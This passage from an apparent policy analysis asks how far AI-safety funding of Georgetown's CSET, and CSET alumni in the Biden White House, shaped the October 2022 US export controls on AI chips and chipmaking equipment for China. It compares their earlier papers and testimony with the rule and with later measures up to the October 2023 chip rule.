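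According to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), others in national security and foreign policy circles were debating whether to stop selling any advanced AI chips to China as relations grew worse. The Pentagon backed broad controls inside the government, and ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would have made the argument about compute much easier to explain. As a rough estimate, a limit on AI chips for all of China had perhaps a one in ten chance of being adopted by October 2022 without the directorate, and about an even chance by the end of 2024. The directorate's largest effect may have been to get the limit adopted a year or two before others would have wanted it, while China could still buy almost unlimited numbers of the best chips.

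Safety advocates don't automatically deserve credit for what the directorate did. McGuire spent a decade as a State Department civil servant, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, and he returned to the department after his time at the NSC. He would probably have been available for the job even if no philanthropist had worried about AI. Sullivan also wanted the largest possible lead over China and could have hired other people who thought compute was important. Removing only the officials from safety-funded organisations would probably have changed the rule less than removing the whole team.

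## Think-tank funding and the move of staff into government

Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan all worked at CSET before working on technology policy in Biden's White House. Open Philanthropy provided nearly all of CSET's funding because it worried about advanced AI. The case for crediting safety advocates with the October 2022 rule rests mainly on those two facts. It is a good case only if, without that funding, these four people would not have worked in government or would have held different views.

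### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Muehlhauser (2019) announced the foundation's support in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* on 28 February 2019, the day Georgetown launched the centre. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* promised nonpartisan analysis of the security implications of new technologies, starting with AI. Matheny, the founding director, said that demand for AI policy analysis had "grown much faster than the supply".

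The Washington Examiner reports that Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Grant records show $105.25 million. The first grant was $55 million over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists another $8 million, which Open Philanthropy dates to January 2021. In August 2021 Open Philanthropy added $38.92 million, and a separate grant of $3.33 million paid for a study of risky biology research. The newspaper probably missed the $8 million grant, since the other three total $97.25 million.

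Matheny, Chhabra and Khan had all moved to the White House by the spring of 2021, so only the first two grants to CSET, worth $63 million, could have helped to put them there. CSET announced a $42 million increase in August 2021, meant to last until 2025.

If Open Philanthropy's first grant helped produce the rule, it contributed to a policy close to what the foundation had warned against. Open Philanthropy thought national security officials often cared too much about technological superiority, which doesn't prevent accidents or arms races. It took this view from *Technology Roulette*, a report by former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, and added that the "single-minded pursuit" of superiority could make such dangers much worse. It hoped CSET would teach policymakers to take them seriously. Three and a half years after the grant, Jake Sullivan said the United States must keep as large a lead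 as possible in advanced chips.

The two can be reconciled. A safety advocate might want a large American lead so that American developers can slow down without falling behind. Or Open Philanthropy may have changed its mind, since it later funded work on enforcing the controls. But nobody could have predicted a chip ban from the 2019 grant page. The foundation even worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and lead to harmful regulation.

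The movement of staff into government was much more predictable. Open Philanthropy listed training staff for "key roles within the policy community" among CSET's main goals. It also wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny, its chosen director, left. He left for the White House in March 2021, and five months later Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $42 million. It evidently didn't mind losing him, though the grant probably wasn't a reward for the chip controls, which officials were still keeping secret.

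CSET describes its influence differently to different audiences. CSET's *Funding Policy* says the centre does not advocate for policies, though its researchers may assess which actions would promote security. When the 2021 grant arrived, Matheny's successor, Dewey Murdick, said in The Hoya's *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, "We've actually been impacting how things are going." A director celebrating a grant has good reason to claim influence, and Murdick didn't mention chips.

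### Why the funder's motive doesn't settle an employee's

A foundation chooses which organisation to fund, but the organisation chooses its staff, and they take the job for their own reasons. An analyst who thought AI risk was nonsense could still have wanted a well-paid job studying Chinese technology. The same Open Philanthropy grant supported three members of CSET's founding team with different backgrounds. William Hannas had been the CIA's main analyst of Chinese science from open sources, Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber operations policy at the Pentagon, and Helen Toner had worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy.

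The funder's motive is still some evidence of what CSET's staff believed. Open Philanthropy chose Matheny partly because he was "unusually attentive" to risks from new technologies, and it praised his team as a source of safety-conscious advice. Someone at CSET in 2020 was therefore more likely to worry about AI risk than a China analyst elsewhere in Washington. It is hard to say how much more likely, so the table relies on what each person has said or written.

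| Person | Career up to the rule | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Head of the intelligence agencies' research arm; CSET, 2019–21; White House, March 2021 to June 2022 | Safety advocate |
| Tarun Chhabra | Pentagon, 2013–15; NSC, 2015–17; Brookings Institution, 2017–19; CSET, 2019–21; NSC from 2021 | China-competition advocate |
| Saif Khan | Intellectual property lawyer; CSET; NSC from April 2021 | Both, on thin evidence |
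| Ben Buchanan | Georgetown professor; CSET from 2019; White House from 2021 | Both |
| Chris McGuire | State Department; research director at NSCAI; NSC under Biden | China-competition advocate |
| Kevin Wolf | Commerce Department, 2010–17; CSET from February 2022 | Unclear |

Matheny is the clearest example of a safety advocate. Jacob Davis's first Jacobin article quotes him as saying, of threats to humanity's existence, that it is "hard to think of a topic more important than human survival". He also urged Congress in 2020 to restrict chipmaking equipment, so safety and security concerns were compatible in his case. CSET's *Former IARPA Head Lands Three New White House Tech Roles* lists his posts, including NSC coordinator for technology and national security. He held them while the technology directorate was writing its strategy paper and its first plan for the controls, but left four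 months before BIS issued the rule.

Chhabra, who ran the directorate, has said less about safety than the other three CSET alumni. Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Tarun Chhabra* describes a foreign policy career, and he also co-led a Brookings initiative on China's growing influence, according to CSET's *Tarun Chhabra*. Looking back on the controls in an interview for the Carnegie Endowment report, he said the United States was finally pushing back in "the tech war that China had been waging against us for decades". He later took a job at Anthropic, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra, Distinguished Visiting Fellow, Hoover Institution* (2026), but that is poor evidence of why he wanted controls in 2021.

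Khan is harder to classify. He has two physics degrees and a decade of legal experience, including work for Hewlett-Packard, according to CSET's *Saif Khan*. In March 2021, a month before he joined the NSC, he told a Senate committee that export controls would help democracies lead in advanced chips. In the same statement, he said Washington should look for ways to work with China to "build confidence and avoid races to the bottom". Davis finds this paradoxical, but the two positions are roughly what one would expect from someone who wanted an American lead and also feared a careless race, though one sentence in prepared testimony is limited evidence.

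Buchanan claimed to have worked for both aims when he was replying to a hostile article, which gave him a reason to sound public-spirited. His earlier work on AI is at least consistent with either aim. Davis (2025), in *DeepSeek vs Deep State*, summarises Buchanan's "AI triad" of data, algorithms and compute, and says he ranked compute first. A person can rank compute first because they want to beat China or because they want to keep dangerous systems under control, and either way chips are the obvious thing to restrict.

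McGuire never worked at CSET. He made an argument about competition in an op-ed that Chivvis and Hsia quote, complaining that engagement had meant "handing [China] global industrial dominance".

Wolf is on the list because Davis named him among the most significant advocates of the restrictions to emerge from CSET, but his interest in export controls predates CSET. He was assistant secretary of commerce for export administration when the department stopped Intel's supercomputer sales in 2015, four years before CSET existed. By the time he joined CSET, the NSC already had an initial plan for the controls. He praised them to Congress in February 2023 and asked for more, but his support doesn't show which danger worries him, because he is a career specialist in export controls.

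### How Buchanan reached the White House

Buchanan entered government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, think tanks and some other organisations. The law is meant for posts that need skills the government finds hard to hire. The borrowed person usually stays on the home organisation's payroll, and the government may reimburse the organisation.

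Government documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under freedom of information law show that Matheny hired Buchanan under an arrangement in which Georgetown kept paying him and the government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. Open Philanthropy therefore doesn't seem to have paid for his work in the White House. However, he had a professorship waiting at Georgetown, whose think tank depended on the foundation, and it is reasonable to ask about that. He later moved to Johns Hopkins, according to the author biography in AbeBooks' *Ben Buchanan*.

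The newspaper's larger complaint is about Anthropic. Moskovitz invested in the company's first funding round in early 2021, about when Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration, and Anthropic later campaigned to keep the chip controls. This is a weak explanation for the rule, because officials were already looking for chokepoints in China's chip supply when Anthropic was raising its first money, and the letter that the newspaper cites went to the Trump administration in 2025. Trump rescinded only the later Diffusion Rule, although the article says he rescinded the rule restricting chip exports. The article also concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them, without dictating anything.

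Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. His reply is a good answer to a charge that he took instructions from a donor, and nobody has produced evidence against it. But it doesn't address another way a donor can affect policy, which is to pay for the years in which a future official studies a problem and gets known for it.

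Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made the broadest attack on the hiring law. In July 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Commerce and Transportation departments, asking which staff they had borrowed to carry out Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports his reasoning that agencies could hardly have finished all the work the order required without outside fellows. He named Moskovitz and claimed that large AI companies were using such fellows to shape policy against their competitors. Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) reports that in September he wrote to Matheny, by then head of the RAND Corporation, to ask about RAND's part in drafting the order.

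These letters concern the executive order, and their argument doesn't fit the chip controls well. A rule that stopped Nvidia from selling its best products in China does not look like an attempt to protect a dominant technology company. Cruz also described the programme as a source of free talent, which wasn't true of Buchanan. But he noted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* (2024) that agencies don't have to report these assignments to the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency. So there may be no complete list of the outside staff who were in government while the rule was being developed, and anyone counting them has to rely on press reports and published biographies.

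### Did the money change policy, or did the administration hire who was available?

Open Philanthropy's money may have put people into government who changed its policies. Davis makes the strongest version of this claim in Jacobin, arguing that CSET alumni were ideally placed to dictate the controls and had written at length about wanting them. Alternatively, an administration already set on restricting China's technology may have sought experts and found many of them at CSET. Davis's evidence, which consists of job histories and earlier papers, is consistent with both explanations.

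Chivvis and Hsia provide better evidence of influence. They report that many of Biden's top technology advisers had developed their thinking on AI and chips at institutes such as CSET before taking office. They also cite research by CSET and NSCAI, which showed how hard chipmaking machines would be to replace, as grounds for rejecting the Treasury's view that China would soon build its own chips. The structure of the new government helped too, because White House staff could start work at once while senior officials in the departments waited for Senate confirmation. This gave whoever held the NSC technology posts in early 2021 a head start.

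But the administration already had views on China. At its first interagency meetings, officials heard that all work on China should continue as before. In 2019 Ely Ratner, who later ran Indo-Pacific policy at the Pentagon, had called for "more powerful safeguards" around America's technological advantages. That same year, Sullivan and Kurt Campbell, who became the White House coordinator for the region, had published their case for long-term competition with China. None of this amounts to a countrywide limit on AI chips, but it does mean that a candidate who favoured restrictions would have been attractive in 2021 regardless of who had paid their previous salary.

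A better way to separate the two readings is to ask what each person would have been doing if CSET had never opened.

Matheny had already run the intelligence agencies' research arm, helped lead the task force that wrote the government's 2016 research plan for AI, and sat on the national security commission. A Democratic White House would have considered him for a technology post anyway. Chhabra had served on Obama's NSC, and ICAS's *Tarun Chhabra* notes that he worked closely with many of Biden's senior foreign policy staff, so he would very probably have got some job too. Buchanan was a Georgetown professor with a book on cybersecurity, and the university could have lent him to the government without a think tank's involvement. But his connection to Matheny, who hired him, came through CSET.

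Khan is the best case for influence. Nothing in his published biographies suggests that he worked on China or export controls before CSET, which employed him to study chip supply chains and AI policy. Without that job he might well have kept practising law. After the NSC he became the Commerce Secretary's chief adviser on AI, and he has also advised the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, according to IFP's *Saif Khan*. So people whose main concern was China also valued his expertise, and they might have hired any other chip analyst with the same knowledge, though there can't have been many in 2021.

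Given that shortage, Matheny's remark about supply and demand doesn't clearly favor either side. If experts were scarce, the administration had little choice but to hire from CSET, which supports the selection reading. But a foundation that spent $55 million on producing more experts could then also have made a real difference to what the government could do.

The number of CSET alumni in the White House is decent evidence that connections mattered, but it doesn't show that concern about AI risk did. Four of the first five people in the table came from CSET, which would be mildly surprising if the White House had hired at random from the qualified people in Washington. If CSET employed 40 percent of those people, random hiring would fill at least four of five posts from CSET about 9 percent of the time. If it employed 60 percent, the figure would be about 34 percent. (Both shares are invented.)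 But people hire colleagues they know, as Matheny did, and critics picked out these names partly because of where they had worked.

McGuire is a useful comparison because he was a State Department official who evidently also came to see chips as the place to put pressure on China, without having worked at CSET. The comparison is imperfect, since he directed research for a commission that cited Khan's work and had Matheny as a member.

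The published accounts do not show who proposed Chhabra and Khan, who else was on the shortlist, or what Sullivan's team asked them to do. Hiring records with these details would be better evidence of how much the appointments mattered than more career histories. If Sullivan already wanted broad chip controls and chose among several people willing to write them, the appointments were mostly a result of that policy rather than its cause. If he gave Chhabra a general brief on technology and Chhabra proposed the controls, Chhabra's appointment mattered much more. If Matheny recommended Khan and nobody else had a comparable candidate, CSET's network mattered as well.

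Chhabra's older writing could provide another test. He was plainly worried about China before he joined CSET, so that concern can't have come from his work there. But he may have come to believe at CSET that a country's total compute decides how far its AI can go, which was the directorate's reason for covering all of China. If he was already making that argument at Brookings, he got little from CSET beyond a job. If it first appears in his work after 2019, Open Philanthropy's money probably did influence the rule, through an official who wanted to beat China and had learned about compute from colleagues paid to study the risks of AI.

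On the evidence so far, selection explains the senior appointments fairly well. Influence is more plausible for Khan's expertise and the idea about compute, which bear most directly on the countrywide limit. Davis's phrase "carefully directed" goes well beyond this evidence. It implies that CSET had a policy and got its people to carry it out, but its analysts disagreed with each other. Davis himself points out that one of them, Jack Corrigan, had been arguing since 2021 for more attention to talent, and in December 2024 warned against relying entirely on enormous models. Davis dismisses the warning as a late hedge, which is hard to reconcile with what Corrigan had been arguing since 2021.

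### What effective altruists made of the rule

Early discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, suggests that the movement didn't direct the controls, since its members might have been expected to know what they were for if it had. Within days of the rule, someone posted a hurried summary and a list of questions. The author couldn't tell whether the controls would hold China back by years or by decades. Less trade between the two countries might make war more likely, or the delay might put off a dangerous moment when China overtook the United States. The author concluded that the net effect on existential risk was unclear, and was surprised by how strong the policy was and how little anyone had discussed its side effects. A commenter was just as surprised, and rather impressed that somebody in government had thought it through.

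This is slight evidence against the idea of a movement with an agreed plan. Officials had kept the rule secret, so a forum contributor probably wouldn't have known about it even if a few well-placed effective altruists had written all of it. If such a post had a 0.6 chance of appearing in that case and a 0.8 chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio would be 1.33 against direction by the movement, or a little over one decibel on Fairfield and Charman's scale.

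The post is better evidence about motives. In October 2022 effective altruists had no settled view on whether cutting off China's chips would make AI safer, and at least one of them thought it might make AI less safe. An official who cared about AI risk could therefore have supported or opposed the controls in the White House debate. If Matheny or Khan backed them for safety reasons, that was their own judgement, which others with the same worries did not yet share.

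## Testimony and policy papers compared with the rule

Matheny and Khan had both published their views on chip controls before they joined the White House. They wanted the United States and its allies to stop selling China advanced chipmaking equipment but keep selling it most chips. The October 2022 rule restricted sales of that equipment, as they had advised, but it also restricted sales of the best AI chips, contrary to their advice.

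### What CSET recommended from 2019 to 2021

CSET took a position on AI chips before its public launch. In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked for comments on which emerging technologies to control, and Matheny (2019) replied on 10 January in *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*. He opposed controls on most AI software because it is hard to define and easy to steal, and he called AI chips "not currently desirable points of export control". He thought chipmaking equipment was a better target because the machines are large, fragile and very hard to copy, and nearly all of them come from a few democracies.

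Matheny's main example was the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. When the US government stopped Intel from supplying its Xeon processors, China used processors it had designed itself, and the TaihuLight became the fastest computer in the world. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the Chinese industry gained that money and a lot of experience. Matheny expected a ban on AI chips to have a similar effect. He also thought the United States would keep more influence over China by remaining its supplier.

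Carrick Flynn, a CSET researcher, expanded this argument in February 2020 in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn 2020). He called AI chips "not yet a promising target" because a country that can't buy chips but can still buy the equipment to make them will start making its own. He suspected that SMIC had made the TaihuLight's processors with American equipment. If so, the United States had sold China the means to get round the US ban. Flynn wanted equipment controls first, then controls only on particular uses and buyers of chips.

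Two months later Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, proposed refusing China the lithography machines that can make chips at 45 nanometres or below. Khan (2019) had used the same threshold in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*. Khan and Flynn estimated that such controls would cut Chinese firms' share of the world's chipmaking capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 percent. Measured in transistors instead of silicon discs, which gives more weight to advanced chips, the share would fall from 3 to 0.2 percent. China would then have to import its advanced chips, and democracies could sell them to peaceful commercial buyers while refusing the army and the surveillance agencies.

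In September 2020, Matheny gave the subject one sentence in *Testimony before the House Budget Committee* (Matheny 2020). Citing Khan and Flynn, he asked for multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment, but he did not ask for controls on chips.

*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021) was the paper closest to the rule. It came out in January 2021, three months before Khan joined the National Security Council, and it set out eight options and compared thresholds of 45, 28, 16 and 5 nanometres. The 45-nanometre limit was the boldest, but Khan now thought 28 or 16 would work better in the long run. The 16-nanometre limit also put less of equipment makers' revenue at risk, about $1.1 billion of projected Chinese sales in 2021, against $9.6 billion for the 45-nanometre limit. At any threshold, he wanted officials to presume denial when the buyer was a Chinese fab.

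Khan also explained how the United States could use the foreign direct product rule to control chips made abroad, as it had with Huawei. But he wanted exports "broadly permitted for peaceful, commercial uses". Private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, far more than the $15 billion a year Beijing spent on subsidies. He warned that a broad ban could do severe and irreparable harm to the American industry. That March, *Testimony before the United States Senate Committee on Foreign Relations* (Khan, 2021) again asked for tighter multilateral controls on equipment. Khan wanted strict limits on sales to human rights abusers, but no general limit on AI chips.

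### Accidents and loss of control

These authors mostly justified controls by the danger that China would use chips for weapons, surveillance and repression. None of them cited the risk of people losing control of an AI system as a reason. Matheny's 2019 letter and the two papers Flynn worked on don't discuss AI accidents either. Flynn came closest when he mentioned a non-profit that had withheld a language model for fear of misuse, but his point was that AI researchers had been angry about that decision.

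Khan's January 2021 paper is the exception. In a one-page box, he proposed that sellers report who was buying the most advanced AI chips and how many they bought. The United States and its allies could then restrict sales to anyone using AI for military purposes, or developing it "unsafely or unethically in ways that could prompt a race to the bottom". Khan, who made this safety argument for controlling chips, later worked at the NSC while it was planning the rule.

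Khan also had closer ties to safety researchers than his official biographies suggest. He co-wrote *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, March 2021), a review of the US government's tools for shaping AI. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published it, and its acknowledgements include Matheny, Flynn and Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser. Three of Khan's co-authors had already written *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (2019) for a national security audience. These ties make it more likely that Khan was partly a safety advocate, though people also write papers with colleagues whose worries they don't share.

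However, the policy in Khan's box is quite different from the one BIS adopted. His proposal would have let a Chinese company keep buying chips if it developed AI carefully and for civilian purposes. The 2022 rule cut off that company but let a careless American one buy as many chips as it liked. The rule therefore fits a wish to stay ahead of China better than Khan's safety argument. That is only modest evidence about motive, since a safety advocate might have decided that nobody could check how carefully Chinese companies worked, and that slowing all of them was safer.

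The other papers don't mention accidents either, but this is even weaker evidence, because Commerce had asked about national security and Matheny answered the question. The testimony is a little more informative. Matheny told the House that the government should fund several kinds of research, including safety. Khan told the Senate that AI systems were "fragile and error-prone" and that using them in critical systems without checking them posed grave risks. Both were willing to raise safety before Congress, but neither gave it there as a reason to restrict equipment or chips.

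### The rule set against the proposals

The table compares the main parts of the rule with three sets of proposals: CSET's papers and testimony, the two reports by the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), and letters from the Republicans McCaul, Cotton and Rubio in April 2021 and March 2022. The last column gives the earliest proposal from these three sets only, although the government had sometimes acted earlier, as when the Trump administration pressed the Dutch over lithography machines in 2018.

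| Part of the October 2022 rule | CSET | NSCAI | Republicans in Congress | First of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for advanced chipmaking machines | Yes, with allies | Yes, alone and with allies, November 2019 | Yes, for SMIC | Matheny, January 2019 |
| 16/14-nanometre limit for logic chips | 45 at first; 28 or 16 from January 2021 | Mainly concerned with machines for 16 and below, March 2021 | 16, for SMIC, March 2022 | Khan, January 2021 |
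| Licence depends on what a Chinese fab makes, whoever owns it | An option, January 2021 | None | For SMIC only | Khan, January 2021 |
| Separate limits for memory chips | None | None | None | Nobody |
| Limits on US persons who help advanced fabs | Same aim, through controls on equipment and know-how | Expected its controls to complicate repairs | None | Nobody, in this form |
| Limits on parts for Chinese equipment makers | For parts of the most advanced lithography machines | None | None | Khan, in part |
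| Controls on chips for supercomputers | Refuse chips to supercomputing organisations | None | Restrict software for designing such chips, April 2021 | Khan, January 2021 |
| Foreign direct product rule for chips | An option, for narrow uses | None | For Chinese designers of advanced chips, April 2021 | Khan, January 2021 |
| AI chip limit for all of China | Opposed; wanted sales reports and targeted limits | Opposed; wanted certificates and sales reports | None for chips bought from US firms | Nobody |
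| Threshold that includes connection speed | None | None | None | Nobody |

CSET proposed most of the equipment controls first. The third row is the closest match to the rule. For tools that can make both old and new chips, Khan suggested denying licences for fabs working at 16 nanometres or below and granting them for older fabs. BIS adopted almost the same policy for logic chips in 2022, but applied it to any item under US jurisdiction. Rubio and McCaul later asked for something similar, but for a single company.

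The "US persons" control also has a partial precedent in CSET's work. Khan and Flynn expected equipment controls to make it illegal for American, Dutch and Japanese experts to help Chinese equipment makers, and to stop equipment companies from repairing machines they had already sold. They pointed to Fujian Jinhua, which halted production after foreign support staff left. BIS had the same goal but restricted people directly instead of through equipment controls.

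Khan had written that allied countries should apply such controls together or not at all, but BIS acted alone. BIS also left out his proposal to check who was renting large amounts of compute through the cloud, which would have closed an obvious gap in a limit on AI chips.

### Why the AI chip limit doesn't match

Davis wrote that CSET alumni had argued at length for the controls before taking office. That is true of the equipment controls but not of the countrywide limit on AI chips, which is the part of the rule that earlier policy explains least well. CSET had argued against a chip ban for much the same reasons the Treasury later gave, but it also wanted to withhold the machines China would need to build its own chip industry.

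The rule conflicts with Flynn's and Khan's advice less than it appears to. Flynn objected to restricting chips before equipment, and BIS restricted both at once. Khan's warning about lost sales concerned chips in general, while the rule covered only the fastest ones and left most of the chip trade unrestricted. But Khan also included a box on the most advanced AI chips, and even for those he wanted reports on sales first and narrow restrictions only if necessary.

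The idea of a countrywide limit may have come from somebody else, such as Chhabra, McGuire or Sullivan. Or Khan and Matheny may have changed their minds in office. They would have seen intelligence about Chinese buyers, and they worked with people who expected AI to improve exponentially with compute. That wouldn't have been a large reversal, since CSET had said only that chips were "not yet" a good target. It is also possible that they had wanted a broad limit all along and asked for what they thought Washington would accept.

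The papers don't show which explanation is right, but they are evidence against the idea that CSET had a plan for the AI chip limit and sent its staff into government to carry it out. Suppose the chance that CSET would publish advice against a broad limit was 0.1 if it was planning one and 0.5 if it wasn't. (Both numbers are invented.) The likelihood ratio would be 5 to 1 against a plan, or about 7 decibels on Fairfield and Charman's scale. The advice isn't evidence against a change of mind in office, because people who later changed their minds would have published the same papers.

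The order of events fits a change of mind fairly well. The part of the plan that CSET had recommended came first, and the part it had advised against came once its alumni were in office. But the order would be the same if Chhabra or Sullivan had proposed the AI chip limit and Khan had argued against it. A 2021 memo in which Khan recommended or opposed a countrywide limit would be much stronger evidence than his published work.

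### Why similar proposals can mislead

Matheny's letter and Flynn's brief tell the TaihuLight story in nearly the same words, and both date the Intel ban to 2016, a year too late. Two people would be unlikely to make that mistake independently, so Flynn probably adapted the letter, or both men worked from the same draft. The matches between CSET's papers and the rule are weaker evidence of copying, because they are all sensible ideas that other people could have had too.

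Officials might well have arrived at the 16-nanometre limit without reading Khan, by asking an engineer where to draw the line. The structure of the transistor changes at about that point, so chipmakers need new tools, and China had very little capacity beyond it. Khan had also compared four thresholds, so one of them was likely to be close to whatever BIS chose.

Shared phrases can be just as misleading. Khan wrote that if the United States restricted its own machines, it would have "skin in the game" and encourage the Dutch and Japanese to join. Estevez used the same phrase after the rule came out and attributed it to the allies. The phrase is so common that this overlap is almost no evidence of influence.

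CSET was also one of several think tanks working on the subject. In April 2020, the month of Khan and Flynn's paper, CNAS's *Countering China's Technonationalism* called for a new approach to high-end technology exports, using chips as its case study. ITIF (2020) opposed unilateral controls and wanted chipmaking countries to agree on joint ones. CSIS's *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China* warned that overly broad restrictions would hurt the United States more than China. By that autumn, Layton's *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security* (2020) had sorted the positions into three camps: no restrictions, a balanced approach and decoupling.

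These groups also drew on each other's work. Khan cited the CSIS article as evidence that nobody had diverted chipmaking machines within China. The NSCAI cited Khan, and Matheny was one of its members, so CSET and the NSCAI aren't independent sources for the same idea. Their proposals on AI chips were particularly close. Khan wanted reports on who was buying the chips, and two months later the commission proposed quarterly reports to BIS. CSET may well have influenced that proposal, but it was much milder than the policy the government adopted.

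Government agencies often ask for the advice they receive. Matheny's 2019 letter, for example, answered a public call for comments. While CSET was publishing its early papers, the Trump administration was also imposing its own controls, such as the limit on satellite-imagery software that Bown (2020) describes. Export Compliance Daily's *House Committee Considering New Semiconductor Export Controls* (2020) reports that Commerce had begun a broad review of how to limit China's access to advanced technologies. An agency already looking for things to restrict will probably end up agreeing with some of its advisers.

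Testimony has a similar problem because committees choose their witnesses. Khan was one of three witnesses at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Advancing Effective U.S. Policy for Strategic Competition with China* (2021), a hearing whose title already assumed a contest. In August 2021 CSET's Anna Puglisi appeared at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Beijing's Long Arm* (2021) alongside Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump. Export Compliance Daily's *More Export Controls, CFIUS Resources Needed to Counter China* (2021) reported that former officials urged the Senate that week to keep advanced chip equipment from China, and that lawmakers from both parties seemed to agree. Witnesses can do little to change the minds of senators who agree with them, though they can supply details and make a position look more respectable.

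Matheny's 2020 testimony is less open to this objection. The House Budget Committee hearing was about AI and the workforce, so equipment controls weren't an obvious topic, and he probably raised them because he wanted Congress to act. A month later McCaul was talking publicly about new chip controls in his role on a different committee, but there is no sign that he got the idea from Matheny's one sentence on equipment controls.

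Kevin Wolf's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2021) shouldn't count towards CSET's influence, because he gave it five months before he joined the think tank. He appeared as a partner in a law firm and a former Commerce official, and said the views were his own.

### The four tests applied

The claim that CSET's work shaped the equipment controls passes the hoop test, a test of whether CSET's ideas were available in time. Matheny had recommended such controls almost three years before officials finished their initial plan in late 2021. This timing leaves the claim possible but adds little support for it, because the Trump administration was already restricting equipment before Matheny wrote his letter. The testimony is only weak evidence, known as a "straw in the wind", since the committees might have heard much the same advice from other witnesses.

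Khan's idea of licensing tools according to what the fab makes is the strongest evidence in these papers of influence on the rule. But the loophole in the SMIC listing was well known, and basing the licence on the fab instead of the machine was an obvious way to close it. If BIS had a 0.5 chance of adopting this approach with Khan's influence and a 0.25 chance without it (these numbers are also invented), the match would be worth 3 decibels of evidence, which is noticeable but far from decisive.

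The claim that CSET's published proposals were the source of the AI chip limit fails the hoop test. None of them recommended a countrywide limit before officials had drawn up their plan, and several advised against a broad one. CSET's former staff could still have influenced the limit by making a different argument in private once they were in government.

A CSET paper that proposed the rule's figures for calculation and connection speed would be a smoking gun for the AI chip limit. Khan's box instead described the chips by type, as leading-edge processors of the kind used in servers. Khan may have helped work out the numbers at the NSC, since few people there knew as much about chips. BIS's engineers could also have taken them from the specifications of the Nvidia products they wanted to stop. Drafts of the threshold with names and dates might pass the doubly decisive test if they showed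 one person proposing it and nobody else working on an alternative, but no such drafts are public.

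## Frontier AI measures from 2023 to January 2025

Between October 2023 and January 2025 the Biden administration tightened its limits on China's chip supply and also began to regulate AI models, including American ones. Chip limits keep compute from a rival regardless of how the rival would have used it, while regulating models means finding out what a system can do, who holds it and how well they guard it. Someone who only wants to stay ahead of China has an obvious reason to deny it chips, but much less reason to make an American company report its safety tests. So the influence of safety advocates should be easier to see in the rules on models.

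| Measure | Rules on chips and compute | Rules on models |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rule, October 2023 | Wider limits for China; licences for 43 more countries | None |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Reports on large computing clusters and on foreigners who rent compute | Reports on training, safety tests and the security of weights |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Protection of chip supply chains | Voluntary government tests before release |
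| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Licences worldwide, with caps for most countries | Licences to export the weights of some models |

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it.

The trend before 2023 is an imperfect baseline for these measures because it includes the October 2022 rule. If safety advocates helped bring about that rule's countrywide limit on AI chips, they also deserve some credit for later rules that merely extended it.

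### The October 2023 chip rule

Nvidia stayed under the 2022 limit by slowing the connections on its A800 and H800 while keeping their calculating speed largely unchanged. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded by dropping the connection test and relying on "total processing power", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800, which was the 2022 limit. The new controls covered chips scoring as little as 1,600 if they did enough calculation for their size. Otherwise a buyer could have replaced one large chip with several small, efficient ones.

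The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, because Chinese firms could get chips through subsidiaries and partners abroad. It said it would normally approve sales to most of these countries, but would normally refuse a sale to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

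The earlier trend predicts nearly all of this. BIS had been closing loopholes since it applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei in 2020, and officials had decided to revise the 2022 controls every year. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, well beyond BIS's 16/14-nanometre limit. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo later said that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, Sullivan credited the Trump administration with pioneering this kind of restriction when it kept ASML's most advanced machines from China. His remark deserves some weight because a Democrat gains little by sharing credit with Trump.

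After the 2022 rule, the chance of a similar tightening by the end of 2024 was, as a rough judgement, about 95 percent, whoever was advising the White House. Advocates may still have affected the details, but BIS said it had worked extensively with its technical advisory committees, which bring in industry experts, to revise the chip thresholds. It also received 43 relevant public comments on the 2022 rule.

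The revision also limits how much credit anyone can claim for the design of the 2022 rule, because BIS abandoned the rule's most original feature, the connection-speed test, after a year.

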